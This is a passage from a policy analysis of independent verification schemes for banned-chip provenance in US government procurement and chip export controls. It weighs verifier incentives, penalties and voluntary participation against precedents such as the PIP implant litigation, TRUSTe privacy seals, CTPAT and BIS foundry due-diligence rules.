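In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once there were signs that a device might break the rules, the certifier had to take every step necessary. The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision in 2018.

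Two French appeal courts then ruled against TÜV in 2021. One accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court rejected another 6,205 because their documents didn't show they had the model TÜV had certified.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in that case but sent the question of damages to another appeal court. The lower court had held TÜV responsible for implants dating from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that 13 victims won an average of €16,555 in a separate decision that year.

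The court that ruled in 2023 blamed TÜV for a lack of vigilance but didn't find that it looked away to keep a client, so paying it from a central pool might have changed nothing. A better procedure would probably have helped more, and the right one closely resembles comparing a chip designer's wafer purchases with its sales. The EU court read the law as requiring a certifier to examine purchase records only after a warning sign. A chip standard should require the comparison every time, because the purchase records may contain the only warning.

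### Why chips are harder to check than smoke

Violations were so common in Gujarat that a few back-checks could expose a dishonest auditor. Banned chips may be much rarer. If 2 per cent of the products that firms submit contain one, a lazy verifier that approves everything is still right 98 per cent of the time. If the accreditor re-examines 50 of that verifier's credentials without error, it has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. For a careful verifier, with only 0.5 per cent of its credentials wrong, the chance is 78 per cent, so a clean record is weak evidence that a verifier is careful.

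The accreditor could plant violations itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer sometimes changes something on purpose to see whether the monitor reports it. For chips, a cooperating designer could submit a file whose wafer invoices don't account for all the regulator chips it sold. A verifier that approved the file would fail the test, and the accreditor wouldn't have to wait for a real banned chip to turn up. The file would have to look like ordinary business, and the test wouldn't catch a verifier that checks new clients carefully but favours its regular ones.

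Independent back-checkers would also be hard to find, because few laboratories can identify a foundry from a chip's structure. The laboratory that does the back-check may have done the original test or want work from the verifier, whereas Gujarat used engineering colleges that could never audit the same class of plants themselves. For chips, most back-checks could repeat only the paperwork checks, with a different laboratory opening a chip when the records conflict.

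Mistakes may also take years to surface, as they did with PIP. The colleges had to return quickly because pollution changes from day to day, but the foundry that made a chip never changes. If verifiers had to keep a few sealed samples from each lot, an accreditor could still check a credential five years later.

### When does a doubtful pass stop paying?

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that SMIC made a server's power regulators. If it refuses to issue the credential, it expects to lose the client and $30,000 in future profit. The accreditor back-checks 20 per cent of credentials, as in Gujarat, and a back-check detects a banned chip 90 per cent of the time. Apart from the 20 per cent, these figures are hypothetical.

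If the verifier passes the server, its chance of getting caught is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. With a penalty of $100,000, its average loss would be $9,000, less than the $30,000 it would keep, so it would still gain by passing the server. With a penalty of $500,000, the average loss would be $45,000, and it would do better to refuse. The two options break even at a penalty of about $333,000.

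More generally, passing a doubtful product loses money when

*q* × *b* × *d* × *F* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance that the product contains a banned chip, *b* is the back-check rate, *d* is the chance that a back-check detects the chip, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the verifier gains by passing the product. The table shows the break-even penalty for the same even chance. The last column assumes that clients can't choose their verifier, so that a refusal costs it only $3,000.

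| Back-check rate | Penalty needed if the client chooses | Penalty needed if it can't choose |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,333,000 | $133,000 |
| 10% | $667,000 | $67,000 |
| 20% | $333,000 | $33,000 |
| 50% | $133,000 | $13,000 |

The penalty can be a suspension instead of a fine. A verifier that makes $200,000 a year would lose $400,000 from a two-year suspension, which is enough to deter it at the 20 per cent rate. A verifier that plans to close next year would lose much less.

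Milder doubts are harder to deal with because they require a larger penalty. If the chance of a banned chip is only 10 per cent, the break-even penalty at a 20 per cent back-check rate rises to about $1.7 million. It would be more practical to let the verifier list the doubtful chip as unverified, so that it doesn't have to choose between passing the whole server and losing the client.

Heavy penalties also fall on honest verifiers. If careful work still leaves a 1 per cent chance of error, a $500,000 penalty for every detected mistake would cost an honest verifier an average of $900 per credential, which it would add to its fee. The accreditor could reserve the penalty for verifiers that skipped a required step, but then it would have to investigate each case. Back-checking 20 per cent of credentials at $15,000 each would add another $3,000 to the average cost of a credential.

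### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Running the draw, and time for each verifier to learn a new client's records | A firm that draws a strict verifier can withdraw |
| Pooled fees | Administering the fund and setting a fair price | A client can still offer a bribe |
| Rotation | Repeating work that the last verifier had already done | There may be too few qualified verifiers |
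| Published error rates | Enough back-checks or planted tests to measure them | With rare violations, the rates may mostly reflect luck |
| Insurance | Premiums, which clients would ultimately pay | Insurers have no record of past losses, and cover softens the penalty |
| Liability | Legal fees and higher prices | Judgments may come a decade late, when the verifier has no money |

Random assignment addresses the conflict of interest most directly, but the Gujarat audits that used it were compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, a chip designer could withdraw as soon as the verifier asked for its wafer invoices, then reapply in the hope of getting a more lenient verifier. To prevent this, the accreditor could log every application and pass the file from any abandoned one to the next verifier. It could also let applicants choose between two randomly drawn verifiers, which would help when a product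 needs a specialist.

A pooled fee has to cover the cost of a thorough check. If the pool paid $5,000 for a check that costs $8,000, verifiers would have the same reason to skimp as Gujarat's auditors had. A simpler measure is to collect the whole fee in advance, whatever the result. Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment in 2008. A verifier paid this way keeps its current fee if it fails a firm, but the firm could still hire a different verifier the next year.

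Rotating verifiers seems to do little by itself. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant, and false reports were still routine. Changing the individuals who examine a designer's records every few years would probably be enough rotation, even if the verification firm stays the same, because the supplier audits suggest that auditors who already know a site report slightly fewer violations.

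Publishing only how often each verifier refuses a credential could backfire, because a firm with something to hide would pick the verifier that refuses least often. Results from planted tests would be more useful to buyers and less helpful to cheats.

Insurance and liability work best together, because claimants recover nothing from a judgment that nobody can pay. Euronews (2021) reported that one of TÜV's lawyers suggested claimants had targeted the company because it was solvent, while PIP had gone into liquidation. A chip verifier's insurance should cover claims that arrive years after it issued the credential, even if the verifier has since closed. The verifier should still pay part of each loss itself, so that it has a reason to be careful.

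## Which firms would volunteer?

A strict verifier issues a credential that buyers can trust, but strictness also gives firms more reason to stay away. Because the scheme is optional, a chip designer or server builder that dislikes the terms can easily stay out and sign a certificate instead, as other firms do.

### The firm's calculation

A firm gains from a credential if

*L* + *S* + *Q* > *F* + *D* + *V*.

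On the left, *L* is the liability the firm expects to avoid, *S* is its profit on extra sales, and *Q* is what it saves on inquiries and questionnaires. On the right, *F* is the verifier's fee plus staff time, *D* is the expected harm from showing its records to an outsider, and *V* is the expected cost of finding a banned chip.

The last term is the least obvious. The FAR Council estimates that removing a covered chip costs a manufacturer $150,000 to $500,000 per product, and that switching products costs a reseller $30,000 to $70,000. A firm that never looks might never pay. But an agency or a competitor might find the chip after delivery, when repairs probably cost more. Suppose the chance of a banned chip is *v*, an early fix costs *C*, a late fix costs three times as much, and the chance that somebody finds the chip later is *c*. Then

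*V* = *v* × *C* × (1 − 3*c*).

Looking early costs the firm money on average if *c* is 10 per cent, but saves it money if *c* is above a third, when *V* becomes negative. A budget for agencies to open chips at random would therefore give firms a reason to hire verifiers, even if the agencies rarely caught anyone.

The table applies this to three hypothetical firms, with *c* at 10 per cent. The FAR Council estimated the inquiry costs, $1,118.25 for a prime contractor and $380 for a supplier, and the average repair costs. The 5 per cent chance of a banned chip is taken from the Council's estimate of the share of prime contractors that will disclose one. The other figures are illustrative.

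| Yearly amount | Small reseller | AI server builder | Chip maker with 200 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability avoided (*L*) | $500 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit on extra sales (*S*) | $0 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Inquiries and questionnaires saved (*Q*) | $1,118 | $12,000 | $76,000 |
| Fee and staff time (*F*) | $15,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Harm from disclosure (*D*) | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
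| Finding a banned chip (*V*) | $1,750 | $11,375 | $0 |
| **Net gain** | **−$15,132** | **−$14,375** | **$58,000** |

The reseller has no reason to apply, even if the credential replaces its whole inquiry. The server builder is close enough to breaking even that one extra contract could make applying worthwhile. The chip maker gains the most, and *V* poses no risk to it because it already knows which foundries it uses.

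The $76,000 figure for the chip maker is uncertain because it assumes that each of the 200 customers sends a different questionnaire and that each one costs $380 to answer. The FAR Council's $380 is the cost of one inquiry into one product, and a supplier that has already done the work could mostly copy its earlier answer. If each answer after the first costs $50, the 200 answers cost $10,330 and the chip maker loses $7,670 a year on its credential. The saving also disappears if customers accept the credential but still send their questionnaires.

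A free alternative would shrink the saving further. If Commerce sets up its list of self-certified organisations, a chip maker with no covered chips could sign up and refer all 200 customers to the list. A chip maker that uses SMIC for a few products couldn't honestly sign up, because an entry covers the whole organisation. It would need a credential for particular products and lots, or some other way to show which of its part numbers contain no covered chips. Some of the keenest volunteers might therefore be respectable companies that do buy from SMIC.

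The firms that know least about their chips, like the 44 per cent in BIS's survey, would be more reluctant. If the server builder estimates its chance of having a banned chip at 50 per cent instead of 5, *V* rises to $113,750 and exceeds its combined gains. The builder would also lose the excuse of ignorance, because once a verifier has told it about an SMIC regulator, it can no longer honestly certify that server and must report any such servers it has already delivered.

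### A free certificate already does much of the work

The hardest objection for a voluntary scheme to answer is that the server builder can already rely on its supplier's certificate, free of charge, unless it has reason to doubt it. The value of *L* is therefore only the protection that a credential adds to that certificate. A presumption that the builder's inquiry was reasonable adds little when the certificate already makes it reasonable.

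The table's $10,000 for the server builder is based on a 1 per cent yearly chance of a dispute over its inquiry, a $2 million cost if one occurs, and a credential that halves the expected loss. An honest builder with many signed certificates on file might reasonably think even 1 per cent is too high.

The obvious remedy is to make free reliance harder. Only Congress could abolish it, but the FAR Council could explain what counts as a reason to doubt. It might say that a contractor has a reason to doubt if a public change notice lists SMIC as a source for the part, or if the certificate covers hundreds of chips without listing any of them. If this raised the chance of a dispute from 1 to 4 per cent, *L* would rise to $40,000 and the server builder would gain $15,625 from a credential.

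But this remedy works by burdening firms without credentials. A small reseller would have to read change notices that it may not understand, or pay somebody who does. The government could instead offer a reward, such as faster bid review or a fixed period to replace a banned chip before it ends the contract. A reward would not make other firms worse off unless contracting officers started to favour the firms that have it.

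### Would silence make a firm look bad?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof, so nearly every seller volunteers it. Economists call this result unravelling.

Suppose five firms offer servers that look identical. A fully informed buyer would pay $100,000, $90,000, $80,000, $70,000 and $60,000 for them, depending on how likely each is to contain a banned chip. A buyer who can't tell them apart pays the average, $80,000. The best firm can earn $20,000 more by proving where its chips came from. Once it does, the average for the silent firms falls to $75,000, so the second firm gains $15,000 by doing the same. The third then gains $10,000 and the fourth $5,000. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its server is the most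 likely to contain a banned chip.

A fee stops the process partway. If a credential costs $12,000, the first two firms buy one, but the third doesn't because it would gain only $10,000. Buyers then can't treat a missing credential as proof of a banned chip, because a fairly good server also lacks one.

Two of the theory's other assumptions also fail for chips. The theory assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but many server builders don't, so a builder may be silent only because it hasn't checked. It also assumes that buyers will pay more for proof, but an agency that may lawfully buy either server has little reason to do so. If the builder with a certificate bids $1,000 less than the builder with a credential, it will probably win.

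Unravelling is more plausible one step earlier in the supply chain. Chip designers know which foundries they use, and a server builder facing a $325,000 redesign cares which regulator it buys. If two designers sell similar regulators and only one has a credential, the builder may well ask the other why it doesn't.

### Would the wrong firms apply?

Adverse selection, a less optimistic theory than unravelling, predicts that the weakest firms will want the seal most because they gain most from looking respectable. The two theories differ mainly in how hard they assume it is for a bad firm to pass. Unravelling assumes that proof is truthful, while adverse selection assumes that the verifier lets bad firms through.

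Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives a simple test from Bayes' rule. A seal is good news about a firm only if

*P*(seal | good firm) > *P*(seal | bad firm),

meaning that good firms must be more likely to end up with the seal than bad ones.

Suppose 10 per cent of servers contain a banned chip. Makers of clean servers seek a credential for 10 per cent of them, while makers of servers with banned chips, who are more anxious, seek one for 30 per cent. If the verifier passes every clean server and half of the bad ones, 14 per cent of servers with credentials contain a banned chip, compared with 9 per cent of those without, so buyers would do better to choose a server without a credential. If the verifier passes only a tenth of the bad ones, 3 per cent of servers with credentials contain a banned chip. At these application rates, the credential helps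 buyers avoid banned chips only if the verifier catches more than two thirds of the bad servers submitted.

### Privacy seals

Edelman ran this test on TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. To find out which sites deserved trust, he used data from a firm called SiteAdvisor. Its software visited sites automatically, gave each a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

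Of 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) failed, compared with 2.5 per cent of some 528,000 sites without one. The gap remained after adjusting for a site's traffic and type, and in a comparison of only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

The problem also seems to have grown. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were. This trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman judged the earlier members by how their sites behaved later. He attributes it to well-known companies joining first and giving the seal a good name, which less scrupulous sites then used.

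TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every site had to change something before it got the seal. It also had a point about the study's measure, since its standards concerned informed choice about personal data, while SiteAdvisor measured things like junk mail and spyware that the seal didn't restrict. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users took the seal as a general sign of decency.

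TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. Edelman reports that it revoked two seals in ten years, and that none of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly re-check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The case shows that bad sites had little to fear once they had the seal, though it doesn't show that they sought it.

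BBBOnLine, which ran a rival privacy seal, did better by requiring more of applicants. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, and BBBOnLine's staff evaluated each one in detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with the seal in Edelman's data failed, about 1 per cent, though with numbers this small the advantage over ordinary sites could be luck. The seal also attracted few customers. BBBOnLine had issued 631 in total and had a backlog of applications when it closed the programme to newcomers.

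These figures are also evidence against the unravelling theory. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the popular sites had a TRUSTe seal. If visitors had treated the lack of a seal as a warning, hundreds of thousands of decent sites would have had a strong reason to buy one.

### When the law rewards the seal

TRUSTe's ordinary seal had no legal effect, but the FTC-approved programmes for children's privacy do have one. Under an FTC rule in force since 2000, a website or app that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with most of the federal rules on collecting data from children under 13. This is a stronger reward than a rebuttable presumption. The programme must review each member at least once a year.

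The US safe harbour for children's online privacy hasn't reliably produced careful checking. New York's attorney general reached a $100,000 settlement with TRUSTe in 2017 over inadequate checks of children's websites for hidden trackers. In 2021 the FTC removed Aristotle's programme from its approved list after staff raised concerns that it wasn't monitoring its members properly. Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran automated tests on 5,855 free children's apps and found that most were potentially breaking the law, with certified apps apparently no better than the rest.

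The programmes didn't have to publish their members' names until the FTC amended the rule in 2025, so outsiders had trouble checking who had joined. A chip scheme could avoid this problem by keeping a public register of credentials. Anyone could then compare the register with later findings of banned chips, and it wouldn't have to identify any foundries.

### Volunteers without an outside check

The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster damaged its reputation. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt a code on safety and pollution, but at first no outsider checked whether they followed it, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

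Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants must report to the government. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in their line of business, as adverse selection predicts, and they reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that this kind of self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

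The comparison can't show what Responsible Care's members would have done without the programme. A large, visible polluter has good reasons to join even if it sincerely wants to improve, so joining isn't evidence of bad faith. Members' slower improvement is more worrying, because it suggests that membership relieved some of the pressure on them to improve. Commerce's proposed list of self-certified organisations would resemble early Responsible Care more than a verification scheme would.

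### A strict scheme that almost nobody joined

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a programme much more like the one proposed for chips. Its Voluntary Qualified Importer Program speeds up food imports for companies that can show control over their supply chains. The importer pays a yearly fee. Its foreign suppliers' facilities must hold certificates from independent certifiers under the FDA's accredited third-party programme (FDA, 2025).

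The FDA forecast that 200 importers would join its voluntary importer program in fiscal year 2018, at about $16,400 each, and planned to cap the first year at about 200, according to Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Issues Draft FSMA Guidance for Voluntary Quality Importer Program* (2015). A produce industry representative quoted in Food Quality & Safety's *Pros, Cons of Becoming Certified in FDA's Voluntary Qualified Importer Program* complained that 200 places were far too few. FDA Law Blog's *FSMA Food Import Fast Lane Anticipated in October 2018* (2015) suggested that reaching the cap would be a good sign that the FDA had balanced costs and benefits.

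The FDA's Voluntary Qualified Importer Program never came close to its original forecast. For fiscal year 2026, the FDA expected at most seven returning applicants and two new ones, according to the Federal Register's *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025). That is less than a twentieth of the forecast, although the fee had fallen to $9,620. In late 2024 the FDA had also begun to let members add suppliers and foods during the year, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Updates Guidance for Voluntary Qualified Importer Program* (2024).

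The fee can't be the whole explanation. An importer must also build a quality programme, keep the records and get its foreign suppliers to pass an audit. In return it gets faster entry, but the FDA physically examines only a small share of food shipments, so most importers already get most of their goods through without much delay. A firm that can rely on a free certificate has similarly little to gain from third-party verification.

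A chip scheme with so few members would also cost each of them more. Suppose an accreditor spends $2 million a year on staff and back-checks. That adds $2,000 to the cost of each credential if there are 1,000 of them, but $40,000 if there are 50, which would drive away most of the 50 holders.

### A scheme that thousands joined

The encouraging case is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started in late 2001. Importers, carriers and brokers that tighten their security get fewer inspections at the border, and more than 11,000 companies have joined. Membership is free, and CBP's own officers visit the company to confirm that its paperwork is accurate, a step known as validation.

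Importers were much less keen when CBP tried handing that step to private firms. Congress ordered a trial in 2006, and CBP ran it in China, where the authorities weren't letting American officers make the visits. CBP approved 11 private validators and invited more than 300 importers to use them, but only a handful agreed. Importers disliked paying for something that CBP did for free elsewhere and showing security details to a private company.

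Both complaints would apply to chips. The trial was small and short, and the importers may have expected CBP to get access to China eventually. Still, these companies had already volunteered for the programme, and most refused once they had to pay a private firm to check them. Under a chip scheme, companies that haven't volunteered for anything would be asked to pay for the same kind of check.

A government that wanted more firms to volunteer could pay for the first round of checks. Checking 300 chip designers at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the rule's expected cost over ten years. This would also make verifiers less dependent on the firms they check.

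### Where one check serves the most buyers

The electronics industry already pays for private checks on another part of its supply chain. Since the early 2010s, US securities rules have required listed companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. A laptop maker can't trace tantalum through a dozen suppliers back to a mine, and a server builder has the same problem with voltage regulators.

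The industry responded by checking smelters and refiners. Only a few hundred smelters sit between thousands of mines and many thousands of manufacturers. Smelting also mixes ore from many sources, so it is the last point where anyone can separate good ore from bad. Auditors examine what a smelter buys, and the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, publishes the names of those that pass. The initiative supports over 500 companies, according to a SEMI webinar (2025).

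Smelters join because large customers ask them to, and one audit satisfies all of those customers, as one credential would for the chip maker with 200 customers. But the auditor depends on tags and papers from the mine, and GAO's yearly reviews have repeatedly found that many companies still can't say whether their minerals benefited armed groups.

Chip designers are better candidates for verification than foundries because a designer knows every foundry it uses. There are few foundries to audit, but an audit of TSMC can't show whether a designer also buys from SMIC, and SMIC has no reason to apply. A few hundred designers probably account for most of the chips in ordinary servers. If those designers had credentials, thousands of server builders and resellers would have much less to check.

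This also suggests that chip designers should pay for verification. A designer would be paying to describe its own product and could recover the fee across millions of chips. A server builder that commissions its own check pays to trace other companies' voltage regulators, and its competitors benefit from the result. Builders might still want credentials for complete AI servers in critical systems, where a sale is large and an agency may ask harder questions, but they would mostly be compiling what the designers had already proved.

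### Small firms

Small firms make up most of the market that the ban will affect. The FAR Council counts about 401,000 of the 550,000 registered firms as small in at least one line of business. It expects 30,600 small prime contractors to make inquiries and assumes that 183,600 of their suppliers are also small. In the first year, small firms would bear about $352 million of the public's $489 million in costs. The FAR Council said it couldn't find an alternative that would reduce the burden on small firms and still meet the law's objectives.

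A small prime contractor would spend $1,470.25 on reading the rule and making its inquiry, including $352 for the reading. A $15,000 credential would cost about ten times that total. A small chip designer has fewer chips over which to spread a fee. A $30,000 fee adds 0.03 cents to each voltage regulator if the designer sells 100 million of them, but 30 cents if it sells 100,000, which may be more than the regulator's price.

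Discounts for small businesses can be hard to arrange. In 2015 the FDA asked how it should reduce its importer fee for them, but the comments didn't answer the question. Ten years later it still offered no discount.

A better form of help is to let small firms use credentials that others have paid for. If a regulator's designer has a credential, a reseller should be able to attach a copy to its offer and get the same presumption for that part, which would cost the reseller almost nothing. The model clause refers to a contractor that "held" a credential, so the final wording should make clear that a supplier's credential also counts.

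Small designers need a different kind of protection, because customers may pressure them to get verified. Even if agencies promise not to penalise bidders without credentials, a large server builder could still demand a credential from every supplier. SIA warned in 2024 that heavy disclosure requirements could discourage small and new companies from selling to the government at all, and private demands could have the same effect. Shorter checks would help designers with a few products and one foundry, who have far fewer records to examine.

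Some small suppliers might welcome a verifier. According to SIA, subcontractors sometimes send detailed prices directly to the agency to keep them from a prime contractor that may also be a rival. A small designer with one valuable product has little power to refuse a big customer's questions. With a credential, it could decline to answer them and still prove that its chips comply.

### Would it stay optional?

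SIA's members warned the FAR Council that a provenance requirement could set a precedent for demanding more disclosure, down to the raw materials in the wafer. Their comment concerned a compulsory scheme, but a voluntary one could lead to the same result more slowly. The FAR Council may still require parts lists if more companies adopt them, and each firm that prepares one for a verifier makes that more likely.

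CTPAT shows how quickly a voluntary program's terms can change. It was voluntary for 25 years, but in June 2026 an executive order called for foreign importers to be validated under it or to use a validated broker, according to CT Strategies' *Upcoming Changes for Customs Brokers*. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) reported that CBP issued the rule in November and that it takes effect on 5 January 2027, so foreign importers had 60 days' notice. The Airforwarders Association, whose members arrange air freight, has asked for a delay until July and warned of higher costs, according to The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026).

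Under the new rule, American importers can still stay out, and foreign importers can hire a validated broker instead of joining. Existing members may also face new demands, since Thomson Reuters reported that CBP was considering technology and cybersecurity requirements tied to membership. A company that joined for faster inspections could then have more work to do as a member, even though leaving has become expensive.

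The early joiners benefited. CT Strategies, a consultancy with an interest in the subject, says the rule gives validated brokers a "clear competitive advantage". A chip designer that expects credentials to become compulsory might sensibly get one early, while verifiers have time and it can still influence the standard. Edelman says TRUSTe's founders had a similar motive, since they preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening.

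Fear of a mandate can lead many firms to join a voluntary scheme, but those that join to protect themselves against government action may lose interest when the threat fades. The same fear gives the industry a reason to hold back, because a mandate is easier to justify when hundreds of firms have shown that they can comply. A designer deciding alone would apply, but its trade association might advise all its members to wait.

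The FAR Council could ease these fears somewhat by promising not to require credentials without a new round of public comment and a new estimate of the cost to small firms. It could also give the scheme an end date, so that someone would have to justify renewing it. Neither step would bind Congress or stop a president from ordering a new rule, and companies that watched CTPAT change in five months will probably give both little weight.

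## Could the same arrangement work for chip exports?

US export controls already contain a presumption about chips, but it works against the seller. Since January 2025, the rules have presumed that an advanced processor shipped by a foundry or packaging firm is a restricted AI chip unless a company the government trusts vouches that it is not.

BIS, which runs the export controls, wants to know who designed the accelerators, how powerful they are and who will use them. It has little reason to care who fabricated a power regulator. It also has to deal with smugglers who order accelerators through front companies and lie from the start, whereas most contractors who supply a banned chip will probably do so by accident.

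### A presumption that starts from suspicion

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, addresses the problem that a foundry knows exactly how it made a chip but may not know what the chip can do. Its contract may forbid it from analysing the design file, and BIS says performance can be hard to judge even from the file. A customer could therefore order an AI accelerator and describe it as a less powerful chip.

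Chips that TSMC made ended up with Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, cites the case as an example of how Chinese firms can hide behind shell companies and intermediary designers.

BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have another firm package it into something more powerful.

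The 2025 rule covers logic chips (roughly, processors) made with "16/14 nanometre" technology or anything more advanced. When a foundry or packager exports one, BIS presumes that it belongs to the most tightly controlled class of AI chips and is meant for a data centre. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A designer can also count as "authorised" if it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and lets the foundry report on it to BIS.
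2. **The foundry's own packaging.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **An approved packager.** One of 24 companies on a second list packages the chip and makes the same statement.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has about 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these chips in one package have about 50 billion and exceed the limit, so the presumption still applies. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

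A transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, but the foundry and the packager can determine it without taking the customer's word for it. The first route relies much more on trust, because once BIS has vetted Nvidia, it accepts Nvidia's own statement of how powerful a chip is.

None of these companies is independent in the way a chip verifier would be, since the foundry and the packager both earn money from the chips they vouch for. BIS relies instead on vetting companies before it lists them. A committee of officials from several agencies considers each applicant's ownership, its record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion (the movement of chips to a forbidden place or user). A rejected applicant faces no new licence requirement, which BIS says should keep companies from being afraid to apply.

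For authorised designers, the foundry must also fill in a vetting form and send BIS a quarterly report of what it sold them. The form covers questions such as whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

The presumption applies to many harmless chips. CSIS points out that BIS could refuse to allow the export of a chip well below the performance limits just because nobody suitable will attest to it. Some firms have gone further than the rule requires. TSMC reportedly stopped shipping orders that customers had packaged in China, even where the packager was on the approved list.

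Government vetting is also slow. Authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. From then on, a designer will keep the status for only 180 days after applying for full approval, and will lose it if BIS takes longer than that to decide.

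Publishing the transistor limits also showed cheats what to aim for. In November 2026, BIS closed the second and third routes to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern. It did the same for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 (2026) explains in a Korean trade paper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, that the aim was to stop Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia from splitting their designs into chips that each stayed under the limit. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes, so an honest start-up in Singapore loses them too.

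A provenance credential would be harder to game in this way, because a designer can't adjust a chip until SMIC only partly made it.

### Testing chips before they leave

In January 2026 BIS made an independent test a condition for some chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit.

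Before each shipment, a laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The exporter finds and hires the laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the United States, no controlling owner in China or another embargoed country, and no financial interest in any party to the deal. The laboratory can test a representative sample, but it must choose the sample itself.

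This is the nearest thing in US chip controls to the independent verifier that The Box Commons proposes, but the exporter gets much less in return. A pass only makes the application eligible for case-by-case review, where officials can still refuse it, and creates no presumption of compliance.

Testing chips in the United States avoids having to get inspectors into China, but it can't show where the chips will go. A thousand genuine H200s would get the same result whether the buyer was an online shop or a front for a military laboratory. BIS depends on the exporter's certifications for information about the customer, and says it will routinely check them.

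Those certifications often rest on the buyer's word. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) notes that end-use certificates are essentially "self-representations", and that people who plan to divert goods won't admit it. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recent enforcement cases show that a buyer's certificate doesn't protect an exporter when other evidence suggests it is false.

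### Auditors who look for missing chips

BIS can't check many destinations itself. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods, and that one officer covers the whole of South-East Asia and Australasia. A 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS wasn't effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations, according to Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank.

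Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose giving much of the work to private firms. BIS would accredit export auditors, which could be accounting firms, inspection companies or new specialists. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one. The auditor would visit data centres at random, compare the server count with what it expected and examine a few servers closely. It would report suspected violations to BIS.

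The importer pays the auditor, so the scheme has the same conflict of interest as the pollution audits in Gujarat. The main safeguard is that BIS would approve each auditor's plan in advance and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. An auditor that followed its plan and still missed a diversion would apparently escape a penalty. That seems fair, but it makes the quality of the plan very important.

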